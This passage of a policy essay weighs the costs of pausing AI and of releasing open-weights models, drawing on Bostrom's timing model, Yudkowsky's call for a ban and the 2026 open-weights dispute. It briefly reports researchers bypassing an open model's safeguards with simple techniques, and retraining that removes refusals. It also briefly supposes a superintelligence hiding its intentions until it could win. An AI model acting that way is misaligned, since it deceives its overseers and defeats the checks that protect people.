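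In the comments under Tabarrok's post, the researcher Matthew Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about pauses but set almost the same bar for justifying one. Barnett took the death rate before the pandemic, about 0.7%, as the bar that a one-year pause must clear. Kokotajlo accepted this for people who mainly care about humans now alive. He guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much over 10%, which left little room for such an improvement. He thought a pause might plausibly clear the 0.7% bar, but was sceptical of the ways people said it would help.

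The bar moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, its extinction risk is small, and only present people count | 0.75 points |
| The same, but AI launched now has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 points |
| The same, but that chance is 95% | 0.04 points |
| AI's risk is small, but it gives the people it saves only ten more years each | 0.19 points |
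| AI ends all deaths, but extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives | 0.007 points |

The bar falls as the danger rises because many of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the AI catastrophe. The ten-year case counts years of life and assumes that the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. The figure of 800 billion is arbitrary, but any large number has a similar effect if future lives count as much as present ones. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of delay found this "ghastly" because it makes billions of living people a negligible part of the total.

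Counting future people does not automatically favour delay, however. McAleese (2022) pointed out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could reduce other extinction risks, such as those from synthetic biology. If superintelligence would have prevented a 0.1% chance of extinction from those risks during a one-year delay, the delay must cut AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to compensate, even if deaths from disease are ignored. The choice then depends mainly on how delay changes the total risk of extinction.

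### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, nevertheless compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 without it. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be about 33%.

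Nobody faces quite that choice, so Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when research moves at a middling speed, because a short wait is enough if research is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. The best delay is also longer if people value an extra year less once they expect a very long life, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than it is now.

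In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, and then slows. This often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, an approach called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date.

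Bostrom simplifies 40 remaining years of life to a constant one-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. This is more than three times the actual death rate, so it makes delay look more harmful than it is. Anyone who survives until a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years, so the harm from a short wait depends mainly on how many people die during it. A realistic rate would make his recommended waits longer, at least those that last only a few years.

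On LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom had settled the answer by his choice of ethics, and that people now alive do care whether humanity continues after them. Another noted that Bostrom thinks anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom replied to the first that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it as the whole truth. He had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but according to a note above the paper's LessWrong version, it "might never get done". He also wrote that his models do not imply particular policies on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, left these qualifications out of its heading for the paper, "Superintelligence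 could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though a line below mentioned pausing near the end.

### Yudkowsky's own call for a ban

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, a policy with enormous consequences. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Without one, he wrote, "we are all going to die". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom observes that the treaty they propose would have no end date, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

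In the TIME article, Yudkowsky openly acknowledged that enforcing the ban could lead to war, which is the kind of candour he had asked for in 2007. He wanted governments to fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He even accepted some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky was less open about medicine. He said he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters, so he evidently knew a ban could hold back useful research. But he did not mention the people who would die of diseases that AI might have cured, or discuss whether an authority strong enough to enforce a permanent worldwide ban might abuse its power.

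A critic could therefore accuse Yudkowsky of making the kind of one-sided case he once warned against. The best reply is that his 2007 essay doesn't rule out policies whose benefits far outweigh their harms. If AI built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, it would cure hardly anyone first, so a ban would sacrifice very few lives that AI could have saved. Bostrom's model partly supports this reply, since never launching is the best choice in the model when the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether research can make it less likely. These are factual questions, and Yudkowsky argues in the essay that we should expect the evidence on such questions to favour one side.

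This reply works for the lost medical benefits, which shrink as the danger from AI grows, but not for the dangers of enforcement. A war over a data centre or a lasting tyranny would be just as bad if Yudkowsky were right about AI. He may well think extinction is so much worse that neither should change the decision, which would be consistent with the essay. In TIME he said this about war, but not about tyranny.

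## The post's test applied to open-weights models

The fourth story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is about open-weights models, whose trained weights (parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. 1a3orn imagines a law that requires a licence to train any model above a set amount of computing power. Developers can meet the licence's conditions only by keeping their models on their own servers and selling access, so the law bans every useful open model. The big AI companies' profits double, and soon three corporations make over half of everything manufactured in the United States. An unemployed developer called Darren remembers when people could download a general-purpose model and have it running a robot dog within an hour.

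The story barely mentions the dangers that led to the law. But 1a3orn closes the essay by saying that open models have disadvantages, that attempts to shut them down do too, and that people need to think about both. Unlike 1a3orn, most people who argued about open weights in 2026 did not cite Yudkowsky's post. Its test still applies to them, since people on either side should be able to name the disadvantages of their own policy.

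### What happens when a developer releases weights

Outsiders can study a downloaded model and use it for work that a company's own service would refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open weights can also help with security work. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

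Few people deny that defenders gain something from open models. The dispute is over whether attackers gain more, which is a question of fact. Closed models can also help defenders. In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. But restricting access this way lets the company decide who counts as a defender.

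Open models also increase competition, because customers can run them for the cost of the computing power. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models, thinks companies with closed models want to protect the rest of that revenue. The effect on prices is a factual question and not much in dispute, but how much extra risk cheaper AI would justify is a question of value.

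Open weights also offer customers some independence, because a supplier can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, but not one that a customer has already downloaded. Some people value that security highly, and others hardly care about it. How much independence open weights provide is a factual question. Krikorian argues that companies are increasingly locking customers in through the software around a model, which controls what the model can access and remember. If so, open weights alone will not make anyone independent.

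The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that developers lose most of their ways to prevent misuse. They can't monitor private copies or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Even without retraining, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

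How much harm follows depends partly on what the models can do, and that has changed quickly. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint British and American tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared only in April.

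Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who points out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, though its weights had been available for over a month. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used.

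Both sides agree that a release is permanent, but they disagree about how much this matters. Krikorian argues that a closed company can cut off only its own customers, and that the criminals people worry about were never customers. That is true of criminals who already have an open model. But if the most dangerous models were available only from companies, criminals would have to become customers or steal the weights, and a company could cut off some of those who became customers.

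Restricting the release of open weights would preserve some safeguards and give defenders time to prepare. AISI found that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But a restriction works only if it binds the developers concerned, and the strongest open models come from China. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the security concerns credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced models.

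### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models led to a public dispute. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and let customers control their own data. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) records 235 signatories by 2 August.

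The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that these risks don't justify a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail or be breached. They don't mention biological weapons, against which having the same model may not help a defender much. They also don't mention that Chinese companies make the best open models, which is odd because the letter is about American leadership.

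The letter's signatories also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This can be sensible for a closed model, since its developer can withdraw it when harm appears. But by the time a released model is shown to be dangerous, it is too late to recall it. The signatories admit that release is permanent, but they never discuss how this affects their proposal to wait for evidence of harm.

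Anthropic replied three days later in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. In his view, a ban on use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses.

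Amodei disputed the letter's factual claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building defences would take years. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

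Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. A closed model's developer could add monitoring and tighter access controls and try again, but an open model's developer has fewer options, so a failed test might amount to a ban on release. Amodei mentioned research on making open models safer and wanted tests, not assumptions, to settle whether the risk can be reduced. But if that research does not succeed, his proposal could prevent the release of the most capable open models, and he never acknowledges this as a drawback.

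Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, and Microsoft rents out computing power, so each can profit from open models that other companies make. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Two days after that article, the industry published its letter, and OpenAI soon signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Lawfare reported an unnamed source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei's statement contradicts this in Anthropic's case.

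These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, and to look hardest for the drawbacks that would hurt that side to admit, but they do not make the claims false. Nvidia would want open models to be good for security whether or not they are, so its interest is not evidence either way.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander has less of a commercial stake. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he says that open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because only an open model can truly belong to its user. He also says that criminals could use open models for hacking, harassment, child pornography or terrorism. He noticed the gap in Anthropic's statement, pointing out that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3's weights came out within weeks.

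Alexander stays neutral because he thinks campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after them. In his view, waiting would be too late with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not with criminal hacking, because a few damaging attacks would probably lead to a ban long before the internet collapsed.

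Bioterrorism is a harder case for him. He says that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median attack he looked at killed no one, and that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first small AI-assisted attack would then prompt governments to act. He also raises the best objection to this argument, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may happen while the models are still only slightly dangerous.

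Alexander admits that it "sounds callous" to accept billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths. He also says supporters of other safety policies should "honestly admit the incidental damage" to open weights. That is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2007, although Alexander does not cite him here. Alexander does not mention that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but could not recall the models already in circulation. His plan to wait is safe only if those models are not much more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm.

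### What Moonshot changed

Naming a drawback can be useful because people can then try to reduce it. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

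Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts with a test that gives a model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and three attempts to take control through a recently disclosed flaw. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even with the cuts, the new model is far better at hacking than any model Moonshot had previously made available for download.

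The comparison shows that a developer has options between releasing everything and releasing nothing, and that removing the obvious material takes away only a little of the skill. It does not show how hard it would be for someone with the weights to train the skill back in, or how many real attacks the cuts will prevent. The cuts may also hinder defenders, who need much the same skill to find flaws in software. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find such flaws in neglected old software.

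Moonshot's rule is also weaker than it sounds, because the frontier keeps moving. A company that promises only to stay behind it can release a more dangerous model every few months without breaking the promise. K3.1 Pro did not give attackers the best downloadable model on this test, since by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%.

It is hard to know how much of the change candour caused. British and American testers had criticised K3's safeguards in July, and China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware a week before the launch. Z.ai had also named the danger before releasing GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, which Fasano and colleagues later bypassed easily.

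Yudkowsky's test can show that the industry letter omits biological weapons and that Anthropic's reply omits the fate of open models that fail their tests, but not how much either omission matters. To use invented figures, if releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Amodei and Alexander could agree on every item in the list and still disagree about whether the added risk is above or below that threshold.
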